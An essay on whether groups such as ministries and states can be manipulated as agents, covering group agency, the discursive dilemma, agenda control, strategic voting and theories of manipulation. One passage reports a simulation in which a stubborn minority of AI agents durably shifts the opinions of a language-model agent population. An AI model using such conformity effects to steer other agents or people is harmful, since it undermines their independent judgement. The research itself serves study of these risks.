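# Is Protecting Collective Agency from Manipulation a Basic Interest of States and Institutions?

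## What is collective agency, and what would it mean to manipulate it?

Collective agency is the capacity of a group to reach and carry out decisions of its own. People assume it when they say that a country wants a fishing ground or that a court has changed its mind. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what must be true of a group for such sentences to be more than shorthand for what its members want. They have also studied what manipulation is, though mostly in the case of individuals. Together, these two subjects raise the question of whether anyone can manipulate a state or an institution, as opposed to the people in it, and whether the state or institution then loses something of its own.

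Suppose a transport ministry has to decide whether a shipping firm may run a public port. Three civil servants read the papers and vote, the minister signs the order, and the registry files it. The papers come from a consultant whom the firm secretly pays. He leaves out the accident figures from the firm's other ports and puts the flattering comparisons on the first page. Nobody on the panel is bribed or threatened. Every form is correctly signed, and an auditor who checked them would find nothing wrong, but the decision is in a fairly plain sense the consultant's.

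He deceived the three civil servants, but it is harder to say whether he did anything to the ministry. A sceptic can reply that "the ministry" is a name for some people in a building, and that the only victims are the deceived officials, the cheated rival bidders and any dockworkers who get hurt. Answering the sceptic requires an account on which the ministry itself makes decisions.

### What makes a group an agent

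The usual starting point is Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011). On their view, an agent has representations of its environment, aims, and the capacity to act on those representations to further those aims, so it doesn't need a brain. Shussett's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Group Agency*, describes List and Pettit as looking at how the candidate agent behaves and setting aside what it consists of.

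Their standard illustration, which *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) uses again, is a small robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright on a table. It scans the table, detects that a bottle is on its side, and adjusts its wheels and levers to the bottle's size and distance. It is an agent, though a very simple one, because it keeps to its goal when circumstances change. A sunflower that turns with the sun doesn't adapt enough to count as an agent.

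The same test applies to groups. Pettit asks the reader to imagine strangers on a beach who see a child drowning and succeed in rescuing the child by forming a human chain into the water. Nothing about the group as such determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what those helpful individuals would have thought of. A company or a church is different because it has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans, which is a set of standing procedures for working out what to do in situations that nobody has yet met. Similarly, there is an answer, even if a vague one, to what the transport ministry would do if the shipping firm went bankrupt halfway through the contract, and it would still hold after everyone now on the panel had retired. Pettit counts states among the group agents.

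Two other elements of his account bear on manipulation. First, members must acquiesce, meaning that they knowingly play their parts and accept that others play theirs. It takes little to meet this condition. A worker who signs on because the alternative is starvation acquiesces, and so does one who understands the organisation badly. Staff can therefore go on acquiescing, in good faith, after somebody else has begun to steer the organisation. Second, a group needs a voice, either that of a spokesperson whom the members authorise or one that they construct together through some procedure. This voice lets the group make commitments that others can hold it to, so the port order binds the ministry no matter who shaped the papers behind it.

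### The discursive dilemma

An agent cannot sensibly act on contradictory judgements. A group therefore needs a way to keep its judgements consistent, and a majority vote on each question does not always do this.

Suppose that the port rules tell the ministry to grant the licence if, and only if, the firm is financially sound (P) and its safety plan is adequate (Q). The panel votes like this:

| | P: the firm is sound | Q: the plan is adequate | P and Q: grant the licence |
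|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority holds three views that cannot all be true: the firm is sound, the plan is adequate, and at least one of those claims is false. This is called the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) presents it as a general form of the "doctrinal paradox" that legal scholars had found in the decisions of courts with several judges.

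A cleverer voting rule does not solve this problem. List and Pettit name four conditions that one might want of any procedure for turning members' judgements into group judgements. Universal domain requires the procedure to work for any consistent opinions the members hold. Collective rationality requires the group judgements to be complete and consistent. Anonymity requires every member to have the same weight. Systematicity requires the group's view on each proposition to depend only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. No procedure meets all four conditions, and the table shows why.

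Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. P and Q each have two supporters, while "P and Q" has one. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts both P and Q, so consistency commits it to "P and Q", and one supporter must be enough as well. But "not P" also has one supporter (member 3), so the group accepts both P and its denial. If two supporters are not enough, the group rejects P. It also rejects "not both P and Q", which has two supporters, so it has to accept "P and Q" while rejecting P, which is again a contradiction.

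Real institutions avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions, usually without noticing. The panel might vote only on P and on Q and let the conclusion follow, which gives up systematicity. The ministry then grants the licence, although two of the three panel members think it should not. If the panel instead votes only on the licence, it refuses, but will struggle to explain why, since a majority would have affirmed each of the grounds for granting it. The panel could also let the chair decide, which gives up anonymity.

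The same three people with the same opinions thus yield a ministry that favours the licence or a ministry that opposes it. This is why nobody can read the group's view off its members' views. One has to know the procedure too. Pettit concludes that a group which pursues purposes has to impose the discipline of reason at the collective level, since reasonable members do not guarantee a reasonable group. None of this adds a ghostly extra mind. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, stresses that group agency has "individualistic" foundations: once the members' attitudes and the way they are organised are fixed, so is what the group thinks. It does mean that an outsider who gets the panel to vote on the grounds instead of the licence can reverse the ministry's judgement without changing anybody's mind. (Some philosophers doubt that even groups with such procedures are agents.)

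### Where the group's judgements are

Functionalists and interpretivists disagree about what it is for a ministry to believe that a safety plan is adequate. Functionalists say that a belief is an internal state with a certain causal role, which consists of the inputs that cause it and the other states and behaviour it causes. If something inside the ministry plays that role, the ministry has the belief. Interpretivists say that the ministry believes whatever an observer would have to ascribe to it to make good sense of its conduct, and that there is no further inner fact about what it believes.

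Philosophers disagree about whether List and Pettit are interpretivists or functionalists. Strohmaier, in *Two theories of group agency*, places them with the interpretivists, while Shussett and a reviewer of Deborah Tollefsen's book *Groups as Agents* place them with the functionalists. Strohmaier's own argument favours functionalism and relies on cases in which groups share all their members all the time. If the same five people make up a town's school board and its parks board, they know what they decided as each board, so each board has its own decisions. A functionalist can distinguish the boards by their internal proceedings, but an interpreter who has only the five people's conduct to go on may be unable to tell the boards apart.

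The dispute affects how manipulation can be detected. If a group's judgements are inner states, manipulation happens in the group's internal workings, and one can look for it there, for example in who drafted the papers or who rewrote the voting rule. If they are patterns in the group's conduct, an interpreter may find no evidence of a takeover that leaves the conduct coherent.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn the behavioural idea into a test that a group can fail. They write with networks of AI systems chiefly in mind, but their worked example concerns countries. One draws up two causal models of the same situation. The detailed model has every member as a separate decision-maker with his or her own utility function, a numerical measure of how much each outcome is worth. The coarse model puts a single decision-maker with a single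 utility function in the members' place. The group is a collective agent if the coarse model, in which the group does whatever best serves its utility given what others do, predicts what the detailed model yields. It has to do so after interventions too, that is, after someone reaches in and changes the members' preferences or strategies. In symbols, for every permitted intervention y on the members,

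P(τ(V); y) = P\*(V\*; ω(y)),

where V stands for what happens in the detailed model and V\* for what happens in the coarse one, τ translates the former into the terms of the latter, and ω translates a change in the members into a change in the group. An extra clause keeps out empty cases. Anything at all "maximises" a utility function that assigns every outcome the same value, so a non-trivial agent must also behave differently in at least two different settings.

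The test case for this approach is a simulation of five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point but suffer from the world total, and each country sets its level by a vote. The interventions reduce how much pollution citizens want, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might. A neural network then learns to translate these changes into changes in five national utility functions. The approach is judged by how well those functions predict the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that assumes nothing has changed.

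The answer depended heavily on the voting rule. Treating countries as agents cut the prediction error by 95.0% under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which people report how much they value each outcome and pay for any loss their report causes others. It cut the error by 88.6% under median voting, where the middle citizen's preferred level wins. But under "random dictator", where a citizen drawn by lot decides alone, the agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Jørgensen and colleagues take this last result to show that the translation is hard to learn for that rule, not that no translation exists. They also call the example a proof of concept and say they put simplicity ahead of realism.

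The criterion adds that agency comes in measurable degrees, which vary with the procedure even when the population stays the same. But a high score is evidence only that a country behaves as one agent, not that it governs itself, because the national utility function has the same form as a citizen's. A country with one permanent dictator would fit the model exactly if it were given the dictator's own numbers. So would a country whose pollution level a foreign firm secretly sets, if the firm's preferences have the same form and it pursues them steadily.

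### Citizenry, state and official

Talk of "manipulating a country" runs together targets that need keeping apart.

One is the citizenry. A foreign campaign might use forged documents to persuade millions of voters that the port is about to close, and those voters might then elect a government that hands it over. Every institution would have worked as designed, but on false information. On the account above, the citizens considered apart from their institutions are more like the people on the beach than like a company, because they may agree on some point but have no procedure of their own for working out what to do next. It is therefore not obvious that the campaign manipulated a group agent, whatever it did to the citizens.

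The state as an organised body is a different target. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, note that outsiders can design or tamper with an organisation's decision-making procedures, its structures and its constitutive ends (the purposes it exists to serve). In the port case, an outsider might get the panel's voting rule changed, accident reports diverted before they reach the panel, or the ministry's founding statute rewritten so that the ministry serves port revenue instead of safety. Collins and de Haan ask when organisations are responsible for what they do, and they argue that tampering with procedures and structures matters to that responsibility even when it leaves the organisation's values unchanged.

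Deceiving an official who acts for the state manipulates that person, but whether it also manipulates the state depends on how much authority the state has given them to decide on its behalf. Shussett reports List and Pettit's continuum, which runs from groups in which many members may act for the whole to a dictatorship in which the group authorises one individual to decide. Near the dictatorial end, manipulating that individual also manipulates the group. But if a ministry has a review board that reads the accident figures for itself, the consultant may fool all three panel members without manipulating the ministry.

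### Coercion, manipulation and hijacking

Most of the distinctions in this area come from work on individual autonomy, which roughly means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), distinguished two ways of invading autonomy: coercion, which interferes with a person's options, and manipulation, which leaves the options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals".

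Suppose, in the port example, that a neighbouring state announces that it will close its rail link unless the shipping firm gets the licence. The panel reads accurate papers, weighs the loss of the link, and grants the licence. The neighbour has attached a penalty to refusal, which is arguably coercion, but the ministry's decision process still worked. The consultant attached no penalty to refusal, but he damaged the process itself.

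Raz's line is problematic as a definition because, read broadly, it counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists awkward cases such as graphic warnings about smoking, an invitation to imagine being on the receiving end of one's own conduct, and a good suit at an interview. None of these is obviously manipulative. The same seems true of a shipping firm that shows the minister round its cleanest terminal on a sunny day. Rival accounts define manipulation as hidden influence, trickery, or pressure that falls short of coercion, but each has counterexamples too. Nagging, for instance, is manipulative but not hidden.

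However, Raz's wording has a practical advantage when applied to groups. We can't directly inspect how a person reaches decisions, but a ministry has written down much of its procedure, so we can compare what the rules require with what happened. This comparison is not enough when somebody has tampered with the rules themselves. We then also need a view about which procedure was properly the ministry's own, which is much harder to supply.

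Hijacking means taking control of a group's decisions while its offices and procedures appear to work as before. The consultant did this through deceit, but he could also have used blackmail. Suppose he had blackmailed the panel's chair, who then quietly persuaded the others. He would have coerced the chair, because the threat narrowed the chair's options, but manipulated the ministry, which would have kept all its options and lost the use of its own judgement. We can therefore classify a takeover as coercion or manipulation only once we have said which person or group we mean.

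### What has to be shown

The claim that someone can manipulate a group, over and above manipulating its members, is about how groups work. It has a fair chance of being true if List and Pettit are right about procedures, though it is unclear whether an account of manipulation built for persons applies to groups. Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that such manipulation harms anything beyond individual people, which is a moral claim. A programmer can corrupt a thermostat's settings without wronging the thermostat, and the sceptic will say that only individual people suffer from the port decision. Whether groups have any moral standing of their own is itself disputed.

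A basic interest is one that an agent has whatever its aims, because pursuing them, or being that agent at all, depends on it. A ministry that wants cheap ports and a ministry that wants safe ones both need accurate accident figures and a panel that reads them, so freedom from manipulation looks like a good candidate. But suppose that someone who hijacks the ministry's decisions wants exactly what the ministry wants, and is better at getting it. The ministry's aims do not suffer. If it has still lost something, its interest must lie in controlling its decisions rather than in their results, and that claim needs an argument. Even if freedom from manipulation is a basic interest, it does not follow that others have a duty to respect it. A drug cartel has an interest in keeping its decisions free of police informers, but the police have no duty to respect that interest.

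## How can a group's decision be taken over?

The transport ministry's decision about the port depends on what the panel members believe, which questions they vote on and in what order, what rule combines their votes, whether they vote as they think, who holds the key offices, and what the ministry is for. Anyone who controls one of these may be able to control the decision. Some methods require deceiving a panel member, but others work even on people who know everything relevant. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules mathematically, have worked out when manipulation without deception is possible.

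### Changing members' beliefs

The consultant altered only what the three civil servants believed. Changing a group's beliefs in order to control its decision normally involves deception, though not necessarily lies, since a careful selection of true figures can also mislead a panel. But people also tend to adopt the views of those around them, so someone who fills a room with determined supporters of one view may change the others' minds without deceiving them.

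De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated this with AI agents. A typical population had 50 agents, all running on the same language model, and two opinions to choose between. At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it what every other agent currently supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the answers well in almost every case:

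P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the chance that the agent picks the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to 1, when everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards the first opinion. For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion about 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only about 6% of the time when nine in ten hold the second. A population that leans towards the first opinion can therefore get stuck on the second. This can happen only if β is above 1 and h is small enough (below about 0.27 when β is 2).

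The researchers then added "stubborn" agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. In a test of Google's Gemma 3 27B on "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents (41% of the enlarged population) pushed the 50 ordinary ones away from the opinion they would otherwise have settled on. The 50 did not return to it after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable against non-renewable energy, the population recovered even from 225 stubborn agents once they were removed. De Marzo and colleagues report that in some cases a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to cause a lasting change. The researchers estimate that populations could get stuck in this way for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma and Gemini, and about 30% with ChatGPT.

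These figures are a poor guide to how many infiltrators it would take to tip a cabinet or a court. The agents had no memory, even of their own last opinion. They exchanged no reasons, chose between only two options, and had no information except the opinions of the whole population. The commercial models were small versions with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. A civil servant, by contrast, can reread the accident figures after the lobbyists have left. Still, the mechanism isn't specific to software. If members base their opinions mostly on one another's, a takeover can outlast whoever carried it out, because each member is now conforming to the rest.

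### Controlling the agenda

Suppose the ministry has three options for the port: lease it to the shipping firm (A), lease it to a rival (B), or keep it public (C). The panel members rank them as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

The chair puts two options to the vote, then puts the winner against the third. If the panel votes first on B against C, voters 1 and 2 choose B. Voters 1 and 3 then choose A over B, so A wins and the firm gets its lease.

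If the chair starts with A against B instead, A wins the first vote but loses the second to C, which voters 2 and 3 prefer. If the chair starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. The chair can therefore produce any of the three results just by choosing the order of the votes. Nobody has deceived or threatened the voters, and every voter has voted sincerely in both rounds.

This works because the majority's preferences form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. To get a favoured option chosen, the chair only has to hold the first vote between the other two, which eliminates the one that would have beaten it.

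The agenda setter's power grows with the number of options. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied majority votes on options that differ in two or more respects, such as a tax rate and a level of spending. He assumed that each voter has an ideal point, prefers options closer to it, and votes sincerely at each step. He proved that, unless there is an option that no other can beat, whoever sets the agenda can lead the group from any starting point to any other through a series of majority votes. Such an option exists only if the voters' ideal points balance almost perfectly around a centre, so usually there isn't one.

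Dividing a budget shows how such a path works, although it doesn't exactly fit McKelvey's assumption about distances. Three regions start with equal shares of 90 million, and the delegate of region 1 proposes the changes.

| Proposal | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First change | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second change | 50 | 0 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
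| Third change | 88 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |

Each change makes two of the three regions better off than they were just before, yet by the end regions 2 and 3 have lost almost everything. The delegate of region 2 could have prevented this by asking, before the first vote, where the proposals were heading. McKelvey's result therefore describes the power of someone who alone controls the agenda, knows what everyone wants, and faces voters who don't look ahead. Few chairs hold that position for long, and most legislatures limit who may propose amendments and when.

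However, the method has worked in practice. In *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), the political scientist William Riker describes a flying club that had to choose which aircraft to buy. Two members, Michael Levine and Charles Plott, designed the agenda so that the club would pick the fleet they wanted, and it did.

### Changing the decision rule

An outsider can also change how votes add up to a decision without changing the members' beliefs or the questions they consider. The port panel's discursive dilemma is a simple case, since the result reverses when members vote on the grounds for the licence instead of the licence itself. Another way is to add members to a court, which changes whose votes count.

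A rule can also stop a group from deciding. List and Pettit showed that a group voting on k connected propositions will avoid contradictions if it accepts or rejects a proposition only by a majority greater than (k − 1)/k. With three propositions, the majority must exceed two-thirds, so a panel of three must be unanimous. The port panel splits two to one on every question, so under this rule the ministry could not decide any of them. Someone who only wanted to keep the port as it is could openly propose the rule as a safeguard against incoherence.

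Riker's oldest case is of this kind. In AD 105 the Roman senate was debating what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had died, perhaps by suicide and perhaps at their hands. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them, and some to execute them. Pliny the Younger wanted acquittal, which had the most supporters but not a majority. On Riker's account, banishment would have won under the senate's usual procedure, because it was the compromise between the other two. Pliny persuaded the senate to divide into three groups at once, with the largest group winning. He argued for the new rule openly, and every senator understood it. But the leader of those who wanted execution foresaw that acquittal would win and switched to banishment, which then defeated acquittal.

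### Misreporting one's own judgement

That senator voted for something other than his first choice to avoid a worse result. This is strategic voting, which is what "manipulation" means in social choice theory. Riker called it the "flip side" of agenda control. Moen (2023) quotes this phrase in *Groups as fictional agents* when he observes that strategic voting can weaken an agenda setter.

In the example with three voters, Voter 2 likes the result that gave the firm its lease least. Under the same voting order, he could vote for C in the first round, although he prefers B. C would then beat B and go on to beat A, giving him his second choice instead of his last. A chair who expects everyone to vote strategically can still get A by starting with A against C. Voter 3 will see that C would lose to B in the final and will vote for A to stop B from winning. But the chair has to guess correctly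 how people will vote, because B wins under this order if they vote sincerely.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking of the options, which is known as strategic voting. This holds for any rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, provided that voters may rank the options in any order, at least three options can win, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins.

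The theorem does not establish how often such combinations occur, or whether the voter would know enough about the others to exploit one. It also does not apply to every vote. With only two options, nobody has a reason to misreport under majority voting. Nobody has a reason to misreport when the group chooses the median voter's favourite either, provided the options lie on a line, such as higher or lower port fees, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her own favourite.

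Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, extended the result from rankings to judgements on logically connected propositions. They call a rule manipulable if there is any possible case in which a member can change the group's judgement by misstating her own, whether or not she would want to. They call it strategy-proof if no member ever does better, given what she cares about, by misstating her judgement. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) states their theorem for rules that accept any consistent judgements from the members, always give the group complete and consistent judgements, and meet a responsiveness condition that excludes degenerate rules. If the propositions are logically connected, the only such rule that is non-manipulable is a dictatorship.

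Strategy-proofness is easier to achieve because it depends on what the members want. On the port panel, member 2 thinks the firm is sound but its safety plan is inadequate. If everyone votes sincerely on the grounds, the ministry grants the licence, which she opposes. If she cares most about the licence, she can vote that the firm is unsound. That ground then fails two votes to one, and the ministry refuses the licence. If she cares only that the ministry gets the grounds right, she has no reason to vote insincerely. Dietrich and List found that voting on the conclusion is less vulnerable to manipulation than voting on the grounds.

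Manipulation in this sense need not be wrong. Someone who votes for her second-favourite candidate to keep out the third misreports her ranking, but the rules allow this, and few people would say she has wronged anyone. Moen notes that members may vote strategically for what they think is best for the group, and that in his examples most members favour the result. Strategic voting need not deceive any member either, since the whole panel may know what member 2 is doing. However, a vote on the firm's soundness is also a kind of testimony. Once the ministry records that the firm is unsound, a bank or a court may rely on a finding that most of the panel thinks is false. Whether strategic voting corrupts a group's decision therefore depends on whether the group was asking its members what they wanted or what they believed.

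Manipulation is also hard to detect. Another of Riker's cases is a 1956 bill to give federal money to American schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. Many Republicans voted for the amendment and then against the amended bill, which failed because Southern Democrats had turned against it. Riker interpreted the Republicans' votes as a strategy to kill the bill, but a Republican who sincerely disliked both segregation and federal aid would have voted the same way. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined many of Riker's historical examples and argued that the evidence does not support his readings.

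### Holding a key office or replacing the aims

Only someone in the right position can use the agenda or the rule to take over a decision, and it is often simplest to acquire that position. An outsider can bribe or blackmail the chair, or get a friend appointed as the secretary who decides which reports reach the panel. This changes who exercises the group's powers, but not the powers themselves. The bribed chair is not deceived, though the outsider may have to hide the bribe from the other members if they could dismiss the chair. If the chair's office is secure, the outsider does not have to hide it.

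How much an office is worth depends on what the rules let its holder do alone. In the eighteenth century a single deputy could end a session of the Polish parliament by objecting, and neighbouring powers paid deputies to object. They didn't need to persuade anyone else. (A later section deals with the smallest set of participants whose agreement settles a decision.)

The most thorough way to take over a group's decision is to replace the group's aims. If someone rewrites a ministry's founding statute to put port revenue first, its panel can read accurate papers, vote honestly under an unchanged voting rule, and still do what a shipping firm wants. A bonus tied to port revenue might have the same effect more slowly, without changing the statute. Neither method requires deceiving the members, who may all know about the change and think it is their job to carry it out.

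Legislatures also legitimately change what ministries are for, and from inside the ministry such a reform can look just like a takeover. The two differ in who made the change and by what authority. The same is true of new voting rules and appointments, so a list of methods can't by itself distinguish hijacking from ordinary politics.

### Do strategic members leave the group in control?

Moen denies that a group has control of its decisions for someone to take away. List and Pettit argued that a group forms its own judgements because the same individual judgements can yield different results under different procedures. Moen replies that members notice which procedure is in use and adjust their votes to it, so the result depends on their preferences rather than on the procedure.

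His example, a committee deciding whether to grant an academic tenure, has the same structure as the port panel. Member 1 thinks that both grounds hold. Members 2 and 3 each accept one ground and reject the other, so both oppose the licence. If both care most about the licence, they vote against both grounds when the panel votes on grounds, and against the licence when it votes only on the licence, so the ministry refuses it under either procedure. If both care most about the grounds they accept, they vote sincerely on the grounds, but they vote for the licence when that is the only question, because a refusal might commit the ministry to denying those grounds. The ministry then grants the licence under either procedure.

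In another of Moen's examples, strategic voting gives a group a belief that none of its members holds. A political party will support cutting greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three claims: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts will not harm the economy, and that they will not intolerably restrict liberty. The party has three members, who all believe the first claim, but two of them oppose the policy and vote against every claim to make sure the policy fails. The party ends up denying that emissions cause warming. Rejecting one claim would have been enough to defeat the policy, so voting against all three makes sense only if the two are unsure how others will vote. But parties plausibly do sometimes work like this, and anyone who treated the party as a single agent weighing evidence would not understand why it had got an obvious matter wrong.

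Moen adds that the agenda setter has control even if everyone votes sincerely. He also rejects List and Pettit's comparison between a group's members and a person's neurons, arguing that neurons do not act strategically. In his view, a group is at most a useful fiction. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* (2024) extends the objection to legislatures, political parties and constituent assemblies. It says that treating them as agents hides the importance of strategic voting and agenda control.

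Realists have several answers. List and Pettit knew about strategic voting and proposed that groups could foster an ethos in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen accepts that if members preferred honesty, the procedure would determine the outcome and the group would control its judgements, so the disagreement is partly about how people behave. He doubts that the ethos would take hold, because members would have to know one another's real opinions, and because a majority that likes the result of tactical voting is unlikely to condemn it. His doubts seem right for a party caucus but are less convincing for a court whose judges must publish reasons that other lawyers will scrutinise.

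Moen's claim that the procedure makes no difference also depends on members 2 and 3 caring about the same sort of thing. Suppose member 2 most wants the ministry to affirm that the firm is sound, while member 3 most wants to stop the licence. If the panel votes on the grounds for the licence, member 2 votes sincerely and member 3 votes against both grounds. The safety plan fails by two votes to one, so the ministry refuses the licence. If the panel votes only on the licence, member 2 votes for it to protect the finding that the firm is sound, as Moen assumes such a member would. Member 1 also votes for it, so the ministry grants it.

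| What members 2 and 3 care most about | Vote on the grounds | Vote on the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Both the licence | refuse | refuse |
| Both the grounds | grant | grant |
| One the grounds, the other the licence | refuse | grant |

In the last row, the procedure determines the outcome, even though two of the three members are willing to vote strategically. Mixed panels like this are probably common.

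The argument about agenda setters has a different weakness. Moen interprets any result the group reaches as the one the agenda setter preferred, but he allows that she may have chosen the procedure on principle, without trying to steer the result. Because this explanation fits every result, it gives little evidence that an individual was in control. It does show that she could have been, but List and Pettit need not deny that. A group can control its judgements if its members vote honestly and none of them exploits the rule, even though it remains vulnerable to anyone who decides to use the chair's powers against it.

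## Do accounts of individual autonomy and manipulation fit groups?

Philosophers have built their accounts of manipulation around individual people. A common example is Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Applying these accounts to a ministry requires deciding what would count as its reasoning or awareness, and some accounts work better for groups than others. The consultant's doctored port briefing is a convenient test case.

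### A doctored briefing

Some philosophers say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising, where a hidden message makes viewers buy a drink without considering whether they want one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that few everyday tactics work like this. Someone who gives in to emotional blackmail still thinks about what to do. The ministry did too, if it reasons by following its procedure, because the panel met, read its papers and voted. To bypass that reasoning altogether, the consultant would have had to forge a signature, or slip the order into a pile that the minister signs without reading.

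The philosopher Massimo Renzo has proposed a weaker condition that fits the briefing better. In his view, a manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons, rather than disabling it, so that the target responds to them badly. The firm's accident record was a reason to refuse the licence. The consultant relied on the panel to weigh its papers conscientiously, and made sure that the record was not among them.

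Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence of which the target is not consciously aware and could not easily become aware. A ministry presumably isn't conscious of anything, so the definition needs a substitute for conscious awareness. Suppose a clerk in the accounts office knows that the firm pays the consultant. If the ministry is aware of whatever any employee knows, the influence was not hidden and there was no manipulation. That can't be right, since the panel was still fooled. It is better to say that a ministry is aware of a fact when the fact reaches the people who decide. Even then, the definition seems to exclude this case, because the ministry could easily have exposed the consultant with one phone call to the accident registry. Organisations with archives and auditors could easily find out many things that they never do.

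Trickery accounts apply to groups more easily. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms for them. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The ministry officially accepted the false claim that the safety plan was adequate, and the flattering comparisons on the briefing's first page drew the panel's attention to the wrong things. Only the norm for emotions is hard to apply, because a manipulator might make the minister feel undue guilt but couldn't do that to the ministry itself.

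A trickery account of groups also helps with a case that has puzzled philosophers since Joel Rudinow described it in 1978. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police refer in this way. She believes nothing false, yet the man seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer. According to the Encyclopedia, nobody has yet satisfactorily explained the difference between the two cases. The difference becomes clearer if the hospital is an agent too. Its rules make the officer's report count as its evidence, so the man has deceived the hospital into acting on a false judgement. The psychiatrist does not share that judgement, but she faces a situation he has rigged.

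The same case challenges the idea, which Shlomo Cohen defended in 2025, that manipulating people means operating them as if they were mechanisms. Institutions are built to be operated, and a taxpayer does nothing wrong when she files the right form knowing that the rules will then oblige the tax office to pay her a refund. The malingerer also operates an institution, but he does it by giving the hospital false information.

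An account based on indifference is the easiest to apply to groups. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, holds that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals to the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. The consultant fits this description whether his target was three people or a ministry. But it describes only the manipulator, and Klenk concedes that we learn next to nothing about the target from it. He therefore defines manipulated behaviour separately, as behaviour that an injustice explains in the right way. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful would have been manipulated even if it were true, because Iago wronged him by causing it. If the same belief had come from a bad dream, it would have been merely mistaken.

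This account is of limited use in deciding whether manipulation wrongs a group, because it assumes an answer. To call the port decision manipulated, we would first have to know that an injustice led to it, and to call the ministry the victim, we would have to know that the injustice was done to the ministry and not just to the officials and the rival bidders. The sceptic denies the second claim. Trickery accounts avoid this circularity because we can check whether the ministry accepted something false without first settling whether anyone wronged it.

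### How an agent came by its values

The briefing did not change the ministry's aims or voting rule. Philosophers of free will and responsibility have thought harder about cases in which someone does change an agent's aims. They disagree about whether a choice can be the agent's own, and whether the agent can be responsible for it, if another person implanted the values behind it.

Structuralists say that an agent's responsibility for a choice depends only on the agent's make-up at the time. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for a choice if, when they make it, they identify with the desire that moves them, whether they came to do so through education, indoctrination or manipulation. Historicists think that how they came to do so matters too. The two sides disagree only about choices whose responsibility does not derive from an earlier one. Both accept that someone who freely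 gets drunk to test how well he drives drunk is responsible for later hitting someone, because his responsibility traces back to his free choice to drink.

The historicists' main example is Alfred Mele's case of Beth. Ann is an exceptionally industrious philosopher. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided, after years of careful reflection, that many things matter more than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and identifies with her work just as fully. A structuralist who follows Frankfurt must say that the two women are equally responsible for what they do. Historicists say that Beth isn't responsible, even for wrongs she fully endorses.

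Historicists disagree about whether to excuse Suzie, whom a god creates in an instant as a normal thirty-year-old with a full set of false memories and some values that she cannot shed at will. Collins and de Haan compare three historicist principles. Mele's principle excuses agents if a recent manipulation suddenly and radically changed their values without their consent. They must have been responsible for their earlier, long-standing values, and those values must have ruled out even wanting to do such a thing. The change must also leave them either unable to bring themselves to do otherwise or able to do so only by drawing on the implanted values. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers hold agents responsible only if they act on values that are authentically theirs. An agent's first values normally qualify, and later ones do if the agent made the changes under its own deliberative control.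 Michael McKenna's stricter principle requires that agents who act on values they can't shed have had the chance to examine and endorse them. Only McKenna's principle excuses Suzie, because she never had that chance.

### Safety, Disaster, Minerals and Labor

Collins and de Haan replace Beth and Suzie with organisations, which they assume are agents able to understand moral reasons. They vary two things: whether somebody alters an existing organisation or designs a new one, and whether the fault lies in its procedures and structure or in the ends that make it the kind of organisation it is.

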